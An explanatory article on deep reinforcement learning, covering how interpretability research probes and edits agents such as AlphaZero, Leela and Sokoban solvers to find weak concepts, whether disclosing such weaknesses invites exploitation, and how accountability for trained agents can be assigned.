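# Interpretability and accountability in deep reinforcement learning, and the risk that disclosed weaknesses are exploited

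## Deep reinforcement learning and the argument about disclosing weaknesses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to make high scores more likely, without being told which decisions are right. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, makes the decisions. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and large companies use it to rank videos, match drivers with passengers and restock warehouses.

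Deep reinforcement learning also makes responsibility hard to assign. A program learns its behaviour through training instead of following rules written by a programmer, so the people who built it may be unable to explain why it acted as it did. Researchers who study the inner workings of such programs hope to explain their behaviour. They sometimes also find weaknesses, which an opponent can exploit once they are published.

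### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers call the program an agent. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets a reward and a new situation. In chess the situation is the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy may assign one action to each situation. It can also give every action a probability, as Saulières notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

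Training aims at the total reward over the whole run. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, writes the total that a policy can expect from a starting situation $s_0$ as

$$V(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything left to chance. This quantity is the value of the situation. Reward measures immediate performance and value measures performance in the long run, in the terms of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). A chess player who gives up a queen to force mate in four earns nothing at that moment, yet reaches a position of very high value.

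Nobody knows the true values in advance, so the agent has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each situation and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, the action brings no reward, and the best action in the new situation has an estimate of 0.9. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the estimate rises to 0.54. Over many games, corrections like this allow a win to raise the estimate for the last move and then the estimates for the earlier moves that led to it.

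Chess has far too many positions for a table of estimates. A neural network replaces the table and computes an estimate for any position, including those that did not occur in training. Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how, in 2013, a simple network of this kind learned Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen.

### Self-play and tree search in AlphaZero

Three years later AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. It combined deep reinforcement learning with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Most experiments on accountability and weakness in game-playing agents concern programs modeled on AlphaZero.

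AlphaZero has one network with two outputs. Given a position, it computes a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, between −1 and 1. The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a series of simulations, each of which starts at the current position and walks down a tree of continuations. At every branch the simulation takes the move with the highest score, and Murphy gives one common form of that score:

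$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result that earlier simulations found after move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N$ counts visits. The first term favours moves that have worked out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program uses the network's estimate $v$ in place of the rest of the game and updates the averages along the path with it. When the search ends, the program picks its move according to how often the search visited each one. Researchers therefore state the amount of search in visits per move.

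The training games come from self-play: the same network and the same search choose the moves for both sides. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random parameters, so the first games were random too. After each game, with result $z$, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$$

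plus a penalty on large parameters. If the network put a position at 0.3 and the player to move went on to lose, the first term is $(-1-0.3)^2=1.69$, and the adjustment pushes the estimate down. In the second term $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the distribution of moves that the search arrived at, and the adjustment pulls the network's own probabilities towards it. Search generally picks better moves than the bare network, so the network improves by imitating the search, and the next search starts from a better network.

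With this loop alone, AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Training took roughly nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go, according to DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, an account for lay readers.

### Why nobody can read the reasons from the weights

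In the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat, the programmers described each position by features that chess players would recognise, such as king safety, pawn structure and the bishop pair (having both bishops), and gave each feature a weight. The program's first evaluation of a position was the weighted sum of these features, so anyone could look up how much the bishop pair had counted.

Stockfish can give the bishop pair a value in a line of code, but AlphaZero has no such number. Its weights combine the contents of the squares through many layers of arithmetic, and none of the weights has a name. Training adjusted them using only the results of games and the choices of the search, neither of which rewards an arrangement that people can follow. The network still represents the bishop pair. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026)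 describes how McGrath and colleagues found it in 2022 by training simple classifiers, known as probes, on the network's internal activations. It showed up most clearly in the middle to late layers, and only very late in training.

The search tree helps a little, since it records which continuations the program explored and how often. But the visit counts depend at every branch on the network's probabilities and estimates. Explaining why the agent preferred one move to another soon requires explaining why the network rated some later position at 0.6, and the tree doesn't record the reasons for that rating.

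Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained model represents and how those representations produce its decisions. It has had partial success. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, and showed that it can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, though how far and in what way varies a good deal between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a network may contain a look-ahead procedure and still choose moves by learned habits that override it. Finding a mechanism therefore does not show that it determined a particular decision.

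Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call deep reinforcement learning agents black boxes and count their opacity as a barrier to trust, legal compliance and debugging. This opacity need not be permanent, and Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers that try to explain such agents or to build ones that are interpretable by design. At present, researchers explain deep agents piece by piece, by experiment.

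### Where the method is in use

Outside board games, deep reinforcement learning is used more widely than most people notice, though with less autonomy than its reputation suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) separates confirmed deployments from the many papers that report only simulations. YouTube has used it to recommend videos, Meta to decide whether to send a notification and how to bid in auctions, and the ride-hailing firm DiDi to match drivers with orders. A recent example is DeepStock, an inventory system documented in 2026 that covers more than a million product-warehouse pairs.

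In nearly all these cases the learned part is small. At DiDi it supplies a value estimate to a conventional matching program. In a trial, BCOOLER controlled the cooling of two commercial buildings and returned control to the old system whenever it found no safe action. Gains over existing methods are typically one or two percent. Rawat found uses in finance only in historical backtests and none in healthcare, and left robotics out of the survey.

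Work on physical machines is progressing, mostly as research. Tyson reported in *Autonomous 5-ton John Deere skid-steer loader trained to perform acrobatic maneuvers* (2026) that a group from the United States and Switzerland had shown such a loader in November 2026. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) deals with a working industrial installation and notes that very few studies in its field do.

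The systems on Rawat's list mostly make decisions whose mistakes are limited and reversible, which is somewhat reassuring when nobody can explain the decisions. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers how they are trained on human feedback and on reasoning, alongside the older algorithms.

### Three claims about accountability and exploitation

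*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examines which concepts a Hex-playing AlphaZero agent had learned. In Hex, two players each try to build an unbroken chain of pieces across the board. A concept here is a pattern that recurs across positions and that people find useful. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two possible links between them, so that if the opponent blocks one link, the player can complete the other. A weak concept is one that the model represents poorly or fails to use where it matters.

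Among the paper's remarks on its own limits stands a paragraph of five sentences on societal impact. It begins by saying that models like AlphaZero are not interpretable and that people nevertheless apply them in important domains. The citations for the second point cover robot arms, drug design, a Facebook platform, stratospheric balloons and chip layout. They also include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is not a reinforcement-learning agent. The argument follows, and it comes to three claims:

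1. Accountability needs understanding. Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences, and the paper calls understanding a model's decisions "critical" for it.
2. Known weak concepts can be exploited. If people know that an algorithm reasons badly about some concept, somebody could use that knowledge to do harm.
3. This risk strengthens the case for finding such weaknesses and fixing them.

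Lovering and colleagues make these claims in three sentences, without a citation or an argument. The checklist at the end of the paper includes a question about whether they discussed possible negative effects of their work, and they answer it by referring to the section that contains these claims. That is a normal way to answer a required question in a paper about Hex, where nobody should expect a theory of accountability. The claims are plausible, and many people who work on interpretability would probably agree with them, but support for them has to come from other sources.

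The paragraph doesn't distinguish between finding a weakness and disclosing it to an auditor, a regulator, the public or anyone else. Claim 2 is about what happens once a weakness "is known", but it doesn't specify to whom. Claim 3 is that weaknesses should be uncovered and fixed, which a developer could do in private, so it doesn't yet support disclosure.

The argument also rests on four premises that the paragraph leaves out.

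Claim 1 assumes that a proper account has to explain the model's internal workings. Suppose a ride-hailing firm has to answer for a run of bad dispatches. It could produce its logs, the tests it ran before release and the name of the manager who approved the system, without interpreting the network's weights. If a regulator can judge the firm on that basis, understanding the network is helpful to accountability but not "critical" to it.

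Another assumption is that an opponent can exploit a weak concept. The Hex agent is a reason to doubt this, since it often wasted moves on cells that could no longer affect the result, apparently because the waste did not change who won. In Go, however, Murphy notes that people have beaten supposedly superhuman agents with an adversarial attack. Experiments are needed to determine whether a gap in an agent's knowledge makes it easier to beat.

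Claim 2 assumes that disclosure adds to what attackers could learn anyway, but someone who can play against an agent thousands of times may find the weakness without reading a paper. This possibility puts Claims 2 and 3 in tension. If attackers will find the weakness regardless, publication does little extra damage and repair is urgent. If they would have missed it, publication is dangerous, but keeping quiet also protects people, so the risk is no longer only a reason to find and fix weaknesses.

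Finally, claim 3 assumes that developers can repair a weakness they have found before somebody exploits it. Developers can know that an agent handles a concept badly without knowing which of its weights to change. The obvious remedy is more training on the positions that cause trouble, but this takes time and may not work. If the repair fails or comes late, the people who rely on the agent are left with a flaw that more people know about.

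## How researchers find out which concepts an agent has not learned

An agent's win rate is little guide to which concepts it has not learned. A strong agent can keep misplaying a type of position that seldom comes up, or that usually arises when the agent is too far ahead for the mistake to matter. To find such gaps, researchers pick a concept in advance and test whether the network's internal activations carry information about it, and whether the agent can act on it when the game depends on it. Lovering and colleagues examined both for nine concepts in Hex.

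### Hex, the bridge and the dead cell

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on the empty cells of a board of hexagonal cells, and pieces never move or leave the board. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges with a chain of pieces, the other tries to connect the left and right edges, and the first to succeed wins.

In a bridge, two pieces touch the same two empty cells, and filling either cell links them. Since the opponent cannot block both, players can treat a bridge as a finished connection and play elsewhere.

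A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it, so playing there amounts to passing. A cell is captured by a player who can answer an opponent's move there with a reply that makes the opponent's piece useless. Neither player gains by filling either kind. Working out whether a cell is dead is hard in general, so Lovering and colleagues used small patterns in which the answer is easy to see.

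Hex suits this kind of study because the right answer is often known. Draws are impossible, the first player wins with perfect play, and a conventional program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The agents came from earlier work by Andy Jones on how playing strength grows with computing power. The strongest had eight layers and played on a 9×9 board. Lovering and colleagues examined 21 copies of it saved at different points in training.

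### Reading a concept off the activations

The first method uses probes, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero's chess network. For each concept the procedure ran as follows:

1. Lovering and colleagues put the concept's pattern at various places on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For the counterexamples they moved the pattern's own pieces to random cells, so that counting pieces would not give the answer away. This produced a set of 2,500 boards.
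2. They ran the network on every board and recorded the activations at each layer.
3. For each layer they trained a linear classifier on about 2,000 of the boards. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the sum is high enough.
4. They measured how often the classifier was right on the 500 or so boards it had not seen.

High accuracy alone proves little. The activations are computed from the board, so they may preserve enough of it for the classifier to learn the pattern by itself, even if the network does nothing with it. The control deals with this. Lovering and colleagues picked a random rearrangement of the cells and applied the same one to every board, so that a piece on one cell always moved to the same new cell. A shuffled board contains all the information of the original, but the pieces of a bridge now lie scattered, and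 a network trained on Hex has nothing to recognise. They then trained a second set of probes on the shuffled boards. The measure they report is selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{probe accuracy}-\text{control accuracy}$$

Suppose a probe for the bridge is right on 95% of the real boards and a control probe is right on 70% of the shuffled ones. The selectivity is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. If the control probe had also been right on 95%, the selectivity would be zero, and the first probe's success would be no evidence that the network had learned anything about bridges.

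A low selectivity score can mean that the network represents a concept badly or just that the concept is easy to detect. Two of the nine concepts concern ladders, in which one player chases the other along the edge of the board. Probes detected them easily, but their selectivity was low, perhaps because patterns at the edge have so few possible arrangements that the control probes could learn them too. Linear probes also miss anything that the network encodes nonlinearly.

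### Making the game depend on the concept

Activations can contain information that does not influence the agent's move. Lovering and colleagues therefore added behavioural tests. For each concept, they constructed 100 positions that the agent handles correctly only if it can use that concept.

For the bridge, the researchers placed the pattern on the board and connected it to both of the agent's edges, so that the bridge was the only gap left in a winning chain. They also gave the opponent a chain that reached the gap from both sides. The opponent then plays in one of the bridge's two cells. The agent wins if it takes the other cell and loses if it plays anywhere else.

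The positions have to be this tight because AlphaZero's training rewards a win in 60 moves as much as a win in 40. In one late position from self-play, six moves led towards the end of the game, but nearly all moves had estimated values above 0.98, so the search had little basis for choosing between them. In 49 of 100 continuations, the agent took more moves than it needed. An observer could easily mistake this delay for ignorance. When Lovering and colleagues removed the opponent's threat from the tests, the agent passed less often, although it may have understood the positions just as well.

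Dead and captured cells need a different test because the agent should leave them empty. In this test, the agent played against itself from the test position to the end of the game, and it passed if it never filled the cell.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one because, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, the agent could pass all the positive tests by following the rule "block a chain that is about to win". The pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, so the particular pattern had some influence, but the tests can't fully show whether the agent learned the concepts or followed this rule.

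Pairs of nearly identical positions give a stricter test. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) used 1,000 such pairs to test whether a language-based Go agent had learned atari, the state of a group of stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. In each pair, the same move produced atari in one position but not in the other. The model answered "atari" for the position with atari in about 73% of pairs, but in most of those it gave the same answer for the other position. It got both right in only 14.6% of pairs. It had probably learned what positions near atari look like without learning to check whether the move produces atari.

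### What the Hex agent had learned

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts, including the bridge, to win the test games. Its performance on these tests began to improve about halfway through training. The full agent, with tree search, passed them earlier than the network alone.

Lovering and colleagues counted a concept as starting to improve when its score rose 5% above the baseline, and found that behavioural tests generally improved before probe accuracy did. They attribute this to the training loop, in which search finds the winning reply first and the network learns the pattern later by imitating the search. The explanation fits AlphaZero's design well, but the two scores are on different scales, and a different threshold could change when each appears to start improving.

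A list of an agent's weaknesses may depend on how much search the agent uses. Search can make up for something the network lacks, so the agent may handle a concept poorly at 64 visits per move and adequately at 10,000.

Where the network represented a concept depended on how the concept was used. Probes detected a pattern best in the final layers when it was connected to the edges and immediately decided the game, and in the middle layers when it occurred in the middle of an unfinished game. Lovering and colleagues saw a similar difference in McGrath and colleagues' chess results, where check was clearest late in the network and the balance of material was clearest earlier.

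Dead and captured cells were the exception to this success. Probes for them did worse than probes for most other concepts. The agent got better at avoiding these cells as it trained, but by the end of training it still filled them in about 25% of the tests.

### Four things that a weak concept can mean

Whether an opponent could exploit the Hex agent's weakness depends on what kind of weakness it is, and the term "weak concept" is used for four different situations.

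If a concept is absent from the network, probes at every layer do no better on real boards than on the control, and the agent fails the behavioural tests unless search compensates. Early in training, the Hex agent's network probably lacked most concepts.

An agent can also represent a concept without using it. Cruz found a possible case in Leela Chess Zero. He replaced the network's activations on chosen squares with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. In several kinds of puzzle, the squares of the player's own later moves mattered. The squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect in any kind of puzzle where they differed from the player's squares, although probes could read them. The network may still use this information indirectly, in a way the method misses. Similarly, in a language model trained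 on board games, probes can read whose turn it is, but steering the activations never switched the model's output from one player's moves to the other's, according to *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026).

Some concepts are simply not needed for winning. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained one agent on a 4×5 chessboard and another on a 6×6 board. On the small board perfect play leads to a draw, and the agent drew almost all its games. Yet it represented being in check only weakly throughout training, which surprised them, because check limits the legal moves so severely. The 6×6 agent did learn the concept. Their explanation is that the small board offers so few moves that the agent could manage without it. (Their scores aren't comparable with selectivity. They corrected accuracy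 $a$ only for guessing, as $2a-1$, so a probe with 95% accuracy scores 0.90 however easy the concept is.)

Finally, an agent can make serious mistakes because it has not learned a concept. *Ishinoshita* is a rare manoeuvre in Go in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return on the points this opens up. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black can save a group by playing ishinoshita twice. An AlphaZero-style network rated one position on the way to the solution at 0.99 for White, an almost certain win. The study suggests that such patterns may be too uncommon in the training games for the network to learn them. The human victories over strong Go programs were possible because the programs also misjudge groups of stones that form a ring.

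These situations can overlap, since a concept that isn't needed may also be absent. Whether a network represents or uses a concept depends only on the network, but whether the gap makes the agent lose games also depends on its opponents. In self-play the opponent has the same gap and seldom exploits it, so training does little to close it. A different opponent could exploit it by steering the game towards positions where the concept matters.

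### Why the dead-cell weakness may be harmless

The Hex agent's habit of filling dead cells is a weakness, but it probably rarely makes the agent lose. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may fill dead cells when it already has a connection that the opponent cannot break, and so could pass and still win.

A pass in a close fight, however, gives the opponent a free move, which can decide a game of Hex. The behavioural test cannot distinguish the two cases, because it records only whether the agent filled the cell, not whether the winner changed. When the agent played first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex. It must have made a losing mistake in each of the other 8%, because the first player always wins with perfect play, but the results do not link those losses to dead cells.

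Researchers could settle this by having MoHex or another perfect player judge the position before and after each wasted move, and counting the move as harmful only if it turned a winning position into a losing one. Until someone does that, the study's main example of a weakness does not support its warning that others could exploit what an agent reasons about badly. The warning may still be right, but its support has to come from cases like the ones in Go.

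### Changing the activations to see whether the move changes

The Hex study acknowledges another limit: it did not show that a mistake in recognising a concept on a given board leads to a mistake in using it. Probe scores and test scores rise together over training, but many other measures also rise as a network improves. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

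In an early example from 2023, researchers studied how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program built on the same design as AlphaGo Zero, handles ladders. A ladder is a chase that zigzags across the board. The attacker wins it unless one of the defender's stones lies in its path, in which case continuing the ladder is a bad idea. On 50 pairs of boards that differed only in this stone, the network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and about 3% when it was blocked. The researchers then copied activations from the blocked board into the network while it processed the clear one. Copying just one of the 256 channels, in the first five layers, produced about 80% of the full effect, measured in log probability. But the channel looked almost the same when they moved a stone so that there was no ladder on the board, which showed that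 it was not a ladder detector.

Researchers have since applied such tests to whole plans. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a Sokoban agent with no tree search or built-in model of the game still plans. They probed for two concepts on each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. Probes given only a square's 32 activations did far better than probes given the board itself.

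Then came the causal test. A linear probe has a vector of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$. Bush and colleagues added this vector to the agent's activations $g$ at the square $(x,y)$:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

If the agent plans with these activations, adding the vector should insert the answer $k$ into its plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the route was the agent's own, and in another 200 it was a box's. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent.

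| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied enormously from one set to the next. Disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent elsewhere. The evidence that the agent uses the concept is the gap between the columns, which is large everywhere except for the box's route in the first layer. This evidence is much stronger than the Hex study's.

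In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up on the same type of agent, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected every channel by hand instead of using probes. They found 59 that carry the planned paths of the agent and the boxes. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, since disrupting 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

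They tried to change single moves by editing the agent's planned path, and succeeded 20.7% of the time with probe vectors but 53.2% of the time when they edited the channels directly. Someone who had only the probes might have concluded that the agent barely uses this information. An intervention can therefore fail because the researcher edited the wrong thing, so the concepts that seem unused in the chess and language-model examples may in fact be used.

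### Tracing a mistake and measuring its cost

Work from 2026 has begun to explain particular errors. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of Leela Chess Zero into thousands of features, most of which are inactive in any given position. They used fixed rules to match some features to chess concepts. One feature, for example, is active on exactly the squares that hold the player's own pawns.

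In the position they studied most closely, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave to another move, a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues found features for the bishop that supports the queen and for the squares that the enemy rook defends, and changing either altered the probability of the mating move in the expected direction. They also found a feature for a white pawn next to White's king that plays no part in the mate. Switching off this feature raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence.

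Here the network represents and uses the information it needs, but something irrelevant outweighs that information. None of the four kinds of weak concept quite describes this, and a probe for "checkmate is available" might well have revealed no problem. However, this is only one position, and the network was tested without search. A search would be very unlikely to miss the mate, since the game ends as soon as it tries the move.

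Other work measures how much each concept contributes to winning, which helps distinguish harmless gaps from harmful ones. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, sorted the internal states of agents for 7×7 Go into 64 clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. Replacing that number changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, which is unsurprising because the policy has no other input. Pravetz also removed individual concepts by replacing the policy's moves for them with random ones. Removing the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, reduced the win rate from 100% to 90.6%, while removing one active in 15.4% of positions reduced it to 51.8%. Removing any of three others improved play. How often a concept comes up is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

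These figures come from games against one weak opponent, the program GnuGo, which an agent in the same study beat 98% of the time with effectively one fixed response. The clusters are also unnamed and change considerably if the sorting starts from a different random seed. They show that concepts differ widely in value but do not identify the valuable ones.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that corrected agents' concepts while they acted. The agents were deliberately undertrained so that they would often misread their situation. Correcting concepts from a set chosen for its effect on decisions brought 87% more reward than the alternatives in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, but only 0.5% more in the Atari game Boxing. How much it matters which concepts an agent gets right therefore depends on the task.

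### Concepts that nobody thought to test

All the Hex results depend on a list of nine concepts from guides written for human players. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, note that concept-based methods typically need such a list or labelled data. A weakness that nobody has named will not be on the list. Splitting a network into features, as Lin and colleagues did, requires no list, but somebody still has to work out what each feature means, and many are hard to interpret. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that methods for explaining networks after training are prone to illusions and often yield measures with little predictive power.

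Language models can now help write the list of concepts. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had eight models propose chess motifs as short programs that return true or false for any position. They kept a motif if it was true more often in winning positions than in losing ones, by more than one percentage point, and did not overlap too much with a better one. This left 192 motifs. In 232 comparisons, titled chess players preferred explanations based on these motifs to the models' unaided explanations about 60% of the time.

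Press and Golubev say they measure whether a motif generalises to new positions, not whether it matches the engine's own reasoning. To learn about the engine, someone would still have to probe it for the motifs and intervene on them. The programs would make this easier, since each can label as many boards as a probe needs. But the filter makes weaknesses harder to find because it discards rare patterns, which an agent has had the least chance to learn. A pattern that occurs in one position in a thousand, for example, can never produce the required gap of one percentage point.

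## What accountability asks for when an agent learned its own behaviour

Suppose a trained agent steers a hospital's delivery robot. The robot brings a drug seven minutes late, and the patient is harmed as a result. The family wants to know who is accountable. Studying the network cannot settle this, because accountability is a relation between people and organisations, and a weakness in the network is only one of the facts they may have to explain.

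### An actor, a forum and the possibility of consequences

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms borrows its definition from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question and judge the actor. The actor is a person or an organisation. The forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.

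The hospital would first have to inform the forum, say a health inspectorate, of what happened that night. The inspectors could then ask why nobody noticed the delay, and finally approve or condemn the hospital's conduct. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the hospital would only be supplying information. The consequences need not be formal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, suffered lasting damage to her public image and career from the publicity alone. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself, either. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act.

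In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adapt this definition to machine learning by asking who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. To help answer these questions, they use an older idea from moral philosophy, that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. Those to blame are candidates for the role of actor, and those harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. But the actor may also be someone who did nothing wrong, such as a company officer with the money to pay or the knowledge to explain.

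Weaknesses bear on accountability through what Cooper and colleagues call robustness, which is whether a model behaves as expected in unusual or hostile conditions. Testing for robustness forces developers to define the behaviour they expect, and a forum can then hold them to that definition.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and trust

People use several other words to mean accountability, and they also confuse those words with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability.

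Responsibility links a person to an outcome, whether or not the person has to answer to a forum for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts people as responsible if they had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. It gives the example of a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit by the lorry behind. If driving on would certainly have avoided the collision, the driver was responsible for it in this sense, though hardly anyone would demand a justification for stopping.

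Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to bear a penalty for it. A company that settles a claim out of court may pay in full without explaining what went wrong.

Transparency doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the information disclosed. The Dutch school inspectorate put its reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on them, although head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

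Operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked the training to judge it, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. In practice they had little choice but to trust the computer, and that trust does not settle who should answer for its mistakes.

### Who answers for a trained agent

The agent cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense. It may produce an explanation, but no court can oblige it to appear, and a fine means nothing to it. Low reward changes a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour, but retraining is a repair that the developer carries out, not a consequence that the agent faces. The people who can answer for the robot are those who trained it, those who run it, and those who own it and decided to put it to work.

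They have ways of avoiding this. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, later one of Cooper's co-authors, described four barriers to accountability in computing:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who is to blame for a harm.
- Bugs: developers treat errors as unavoidable, so no error counts as anyone's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
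- Ownership without liability: companies own and sell software while their licence terms deny liability for what it does.

The usual example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* applies the four barriers to it and adds that the US Food and Drug Administration later changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

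Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold its head to account for everyone below, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the most morally adequate. The first is much easier because the forum doesn't have to work out who did what. For the late drug, an inspectorate could therefore start with the hospital and the robot's manufacturer. To divide the blame between them, or among the people inside each, it would have to trace the delay to particular decisions.

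### What learning from reward adds

In a conventional program, someone wrote the faulty rule. The robot's developers chose its reward, training environment, tests and release date, but none of them chose to send it down a particular corridor. This strengthens the excuse that a bug was to blame, because the robot may not have broken any written rule. The Hex agent that wasted moves on dead cells also broke no rule, since it was rewarded only for winning.

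The developers still have plenty to justify. If the reward subtracts a point for every minute of delay and nothing for startling patients, a robot that hurries through a crowded ward is doing what the reward favours. A forum can ask why they left the patients out and whether they tested the robot in a crowded ward. (Whether they must also explain the network's inner workings is a separate question.)

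Harm is also hard to trace when it comes long after its cause. A robot's wrong turn may matter only many decisions later, when it meets an obstacle. Learning algorithms have a similar problem during training, when they must assign credit for a reward among many actions, and they often assign it wrongly. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, built a small test in which the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. None of the prominent existing methods they tried gave fully correct credit to both actions. Investigators should therefore be wary of treating the credit a decision received in training as a measure of blame.

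The robot may also interact with other agents, such as a program that controls the lifts or a nurse who redirects it by hand. Each reacts to the others, so a change in one agent's behaviour can alter what they all do next.

### Replaying an episode with one decision changed

Lawyers have an old test for causes: would the harm have happened but for this action? With people, the answer is usually a matter of argument. With a trained agent and a simulator, investigators can run the test as an experiment:

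1. Restore the situation just before the decision.
2. Replace the agent's action with another one.
3. Run the rest of the episode. The policies choose all later actions, and chance events stay as they were.
4. Compare the total reward with the original total.

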